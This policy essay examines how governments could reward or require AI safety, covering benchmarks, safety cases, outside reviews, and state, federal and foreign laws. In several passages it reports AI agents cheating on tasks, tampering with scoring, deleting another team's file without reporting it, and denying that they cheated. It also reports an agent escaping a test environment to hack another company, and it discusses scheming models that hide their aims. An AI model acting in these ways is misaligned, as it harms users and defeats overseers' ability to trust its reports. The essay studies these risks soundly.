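Some of what matters for safety may never be measurable. A regulator can count safety staff, for example, but it would struggle to measure whether they feel able to stop a launch. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that reform has to go deeper than specific rules or laws and change the companies' culture. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Robinson in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that people determined to game a rule will find a way.

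### Relabelled research in China

From 2008, China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for high-technology firms whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales, between 3% and 6% depending on the firm's size. The lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit, so a firm just below the threshold could gain a lot by reporting slightly more research spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied the firms' tax records in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) and found that many firms reported just enough research spending to qualify. Their other administrative expenses dropped at the same threshold, a sign that they had relabelled ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research spending.

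If the same share applied to a developer that reported $1 billion of safety spending, $242 million of that would be ordinary costs. The share could be higher for AI, because much of a developer's work serves both safety and another purpose.

There are also reasons to expect less relabelling with a safety credit than in China. The Chinese firms stood to gain much more than the modest subsidy Arbel has in mind. China also had to check many thousands of firms, while a safety credit would mostly go to a few developers, whom a regulator could audit closely. The logs of chip use that Dean and Larsen propose would make it harder to pass off a capability experiment as safety research. Despite the relabelling, the Chinese policy also led firms to do more real research.

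In the study's simulations, a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common, because a credit pays for every relabelled dollar, while a firm that has reached the threshold gains nothing by relabelling more. This favours a spending floor over a credit, although a floor gives a developer no reason to spend above the minimum.

A regulator might look instead for sacrifices a company would be unlikely to make for show. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists several. He says Anthropic's biology filters block so many legitimate requests that rivals advertise their own as more permissive, and that the company held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026. Such choices are evidence of commitment because they cost money. If the government refunded the money, a company that cared little about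 safety could make the same choices.

### Test results as targets

Regulators who pay for test results don't have to decide what counts as safety spending, but the tests have to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether safety benchmarks did. It combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared capability scores with safety benchmark scores across many models. Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a developer could have earned a safety reward by training a bigger model. On some others, including a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

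A government that rewards developers for safety test scores could pay only for the part of a score that capability does not predict. If models of a certain capability usually score 80 on a test and one developer's model scores 83, the government would pay for three points. Estimating the usual score requires enough comparable models, and there may be only a handful at the frontier.

A bad test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not direct a person in crisis to help. Anthropic also warns that scores can change with details as small as whether the questions are multiple-choice.

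Newer tests examine what AI agents do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents from 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to finish the task. One agent, asked to free space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

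OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large shows that developers differ in something a regulator could reward. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so the rate can also vary widely within one company. But some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, so a regulator would want to know how much of the gap comes from capability alone.

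The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, close to the 4.1% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored. It might be better for regulators to reward a model's result in its worst scenario than its average.

The choice of test would also determine which developers regulators rewarded. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for not cheating, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Results can also vary widely by task. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks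 in July 2026, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder to train a model to the test. But a developer could still write similar scenarios and train on those, which may make the model more honest or only better at concealment. Christiano's 2026 lectures, summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The tracker's low scores date from before any government paid for them, and low scores recorded after such payments began would be weaker evidence.

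The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026) that AI models cheat and flatter because developers train them on imperfect measures such as user approval and task completion. A government that paid developers for safety scores would give them a similar reason to pursue high scores rather than safety.

### What a safety case must show

A regulator could instead require a safety case, in which the developer explains why its evidence is good enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case needs a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for each step of the argument and the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper's illustrative objective is to keep the system's chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million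 a year. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the case shows otherwise, and a list of the tests the developer has run is not enough.

No test could measure a risk that small directly, so regulators would have to rely heavily on the developer's argument. For a weak system, the developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing such harm. For a stronger one, the developer would have to show that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They also note little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners think they do.

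Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns that AI developers could end up with paper safety because they mostly argue that a system is safe at release, when it has already been built. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. A government could follow that practice by paying in stages, with the first payment depending on an analysis of the dangers before training starts.

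Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases for the systems that matter most. His standard is a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. He puts the chance that a company meets it at under 20% if the first AI systems that outperform top human experts arrive within four years. One obstacle is security, since the company would have to protect its model from the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which a misaligned model hides its aims. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out well, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of scheming only to about 3%. The company would then need safeguards that cut the remaining risk about twelvefold, and he sees a substantial chance that it could not do this and stay competitive.

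Greenblatt does not expect a company to wait until it can make a safety case, because it would lose its place at the frontier if it delayed for several years. A reward would have to be worth more than that place to persuade the company to wait. If the government kept the standard strict, probably nobody would qualify. If it accepted a 5% risk, more companies might, but the government would then be rewarding them for running a risk most people would consider appalling. Greenblatt would rather see work that could produce clear evidence of danger, but a reward for passing gives developers no reason to look for such evidence.

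### An outside review of a company's argument

Anthropic has come closer than most to writing such arguments down. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from its models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues step by step that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude, one of the models whose trustworthiness is in question.

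In the evaluator METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

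A government that paid for low risk would have paid Anthropic largely because the company's models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. That will stop being true as the models improve, and the review gives little assurance that something else would then keep the risk low.

The review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Reviewers with more access have been able to say more. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers can also disagree with the company. In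 May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Secrecy makes these reviews difficult for anyone else to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that heavy redactions made a related METR study of the company's pace hard to check, but says that publishing the details could help others develop AI faster.

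Evidence from factories suggests that a reviewer's independence matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit on airborne particles when 59% were breaking it. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could make the same three changes if reviews of AI safety decided who received public money, provided it could find enough qualified reviewers.

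### Where imperfect measures have worked

A measure of safety can be useful without being perfect, and car crash tests are a good example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit funded by American insurers, rates cars by crashing them in a few standard ways. Real crashes vary far more, yet the institute found that drivers of cars rated good for side impacts were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor.

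As Holmström and Milgrom would predict, some manufacturers also strengthened only the side of the car that the institute tested. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it chose seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on that test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one protected the passenger well enough to have earned a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger's side, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen it too.

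This worked because tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year. The institute could compare ratings with deaths, confirm that the tests measured real safety, and fix any gaps it found. Nobody can compare AI safety scores with the number of AI takeovers, because there have been none. If a score missed a critical danger, the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself, and there might be no chance to improve the test afterward.

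Regulators can still check whether safety tests predict less serious failures. They could compare models' scores on tests for cheating with how often agents damage customers' files, and drop any test that didn't predict the damage. For hidden misalignment, they could plant deliberately misaligned models among normal ones and pay auditors for each planted model they found. If auditors found all of 20 planted models, the regulator could be 95% confident that the auditors would catch at least 86% of similar models, but the result wouldn't show how well they would catch other kinds.

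## What laws and agreements now require

None of the main AI laws and agreements in place by December 2026 requires a developer to spend a minimum amount on safety or limits how fast it can improve its models. American state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do about safety. The European Union and China also require some evidence that a model is safe, though of very different kinds.

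| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What developers have to do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Set up internal controls and have outsiders check them | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, starts in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
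| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Much the same, plus independent audits | $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before offering many public services | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

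None of these measures directly rewards safety investment. The United States has no tax credit for AI safety, though Eyal-Cohen and Arbel have proposed one, and its general research credit does not favour safety over capability. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. CalCompute could help outside researchers, but it does not reward large developers for making their own models safer. Public grants such as Britain's Alignment Project fund selected research projects, regardless of how much developers spend on safety themselves.

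### Promises made at the White House

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
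2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method, according to Business Standard. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those who measured factory pollution in Gujarat. Some large technology companies also did not join. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

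Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description seems more accurate, since a company can abandon its promises without being fined. Even if all six companies keep their promises, they can still race, as the developers in Gan's model do.

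### Disclosure laws in the states

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights from theft and decide when to use a model internally. They must also publish a report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

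California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, according to an official analysis of the bill from the state legislature. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation equals roughly 42 minutes of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, which came to about $1.4 million an hour. A company could commit several violations at once, but it would take a great many to influence a decision about a new model.

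California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The first fine could have reached $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing power to train. Legislators then weakened SB 53, cutting its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and counting some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, according to another bill analysis by the California Legislature.

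Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. A regulator who relies on such reports may therefore not learn of near misses that could have warned of something worse.

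In November, California sued OpenAI under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

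If the suit succeeds, OpenAI could pay far more for this incident than it could be fined under SB 53. That would resemble Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, although the sum would depend on the company's profits rather than on the size of a possible catastrophe. A company that advertises safeguards it lacks might face a similar claim, which could give voluntary promises some legal force but might also lead companies to promise less.

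New York and Illinois copied much of California's approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws and notes that both newer ones give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits of large developers.

Supporters defend disclosure as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, as long as the reports cover the incidents legislators most need to know about and legislators act on the evidence in time.

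### Evidence of safety in Europe and China

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. They all have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model also has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

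A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk they consider unacceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay below that level. They also send the Commission a report, similar to a safety case, justifying their decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act.

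This commitment could delay a dangerous model, but the company chooses the threshold and does much of the assessment itself. The Commission can challenge weak reasoning if it has enough experts to recognise it. The Act sets no minimum budget, though a company that takes testing and risk reduction seriously will have to spend money on them.

In China, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A national standard recommends testing whether a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Much of the forbidden material is political, such as calls to overthrow the state, so a model could pass and still be misaligned. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those used only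 for internal research. Chinese guidance on AI safety discusses loss of control, but companies do not have to follow it.

### The effort to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard for AI. Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks the United States has to stay ahead of China, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws.

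Executive orders and agency statements cannot repeal state laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that they are not statutes. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 therefore still applies.

But pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's. The White House called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

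Technology companies mainly object to following different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting requirements cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also wants legislators to define what an AI audit would measure before they require one. This second objection is serious because nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden misalignment.

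The argument about small businesses is weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to a few very large companies. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws.

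### What Congress might pass

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require audits of large developers. Government-licensed outside assessors with access to unredacted records would also continuously evaluate developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

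Under that standard, an assessor might approve a model that would fail any aviation safety standard. Jones's earlier work suggests that people might accept even a 25% chance of extinction if the benefits were large enough.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, which is less than a third of Anthropic's average daily operating expenses in 2025. Deliberate violations would also be crimes. This power is for emergencies and would not limit the ordinary pace of development, and it would help only if someone recognised the danger in time.

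The July version of the bill would replace the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (known as recursive self-improvement). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

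Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause advanced AI development. A November article in Reason magazine objected that the ban would make existing AI systems illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would limit the speed of AI development more directly than an audit would, but regulators would have to decide how much AI can help with research when it already writes most of the code at leading developers.

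Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They plan to investigate AI companies, and Transformer says strong legislation has become much more likely. But Trump could veto it. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. None of the three speakers on the panel Keith describes expected a comprehensive law within a year.

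### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The kind of joint pause that Hassabis and Amodei said they might accept could be illegal if companies arranged it privately. American competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models would restrict what customers can buy. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

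Good intentions might not protect AI companies from competition law if they agree to limit competition for the sake of safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, saying that competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

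Regulators have also treated joint delays in technology as collusion. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution controls. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those cases involved technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might endanger it. A court could find that difference important, but developers cannot be sure in advance that it would.

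Some cooperation carries much less legal risk. Rivals can usually share test methods or jointly ask the government for a common rule, and each company can slow down on its own. The regular meetings on standards that the White House accord calls for are probably also permissible, as long as nobody uses them to agree on release dates. Congress could remove the remaining risk by limiting the pace of AI development directly or by exempting a supervised safety agreement from competition law. It has already reduced the legal risk of joint research projects, so an exemption would have some precedent.

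### Developers in other countries

A US limit on the speed of AI development would not bind a company that trains models in China for Chinese customers. The EU can fine foreign developers and exclude their models from its market, but it has little influence over companies that do not sell there. Chinese developers have not signed the White House accord. Xi Jinping had attended a state dinner at the White House the week before with many of the same executives (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

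The administration's argument about China is strongest against a long American pause. If the United States leads by only a few months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a pause of several years would lose that lead. The argument is weak against incident reports or audits, which might delay a developer by days or weeks.

A binding limit on both the United States and China would need an agreement with inspections, like the one *AI 2040* proposes, and none exists. In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covers one use of AI by governments and places no duty on developers.

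The United States can still influence Chinese developers through the supply of chips, but its policy has been inconsistent. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. Members of Congress now want to ban sales of the most advanced chips permanently. A ban might lengthen the American lead and give developers more time for safety research, but it would also leave the United States with less to offer China in exchange for a common limit.
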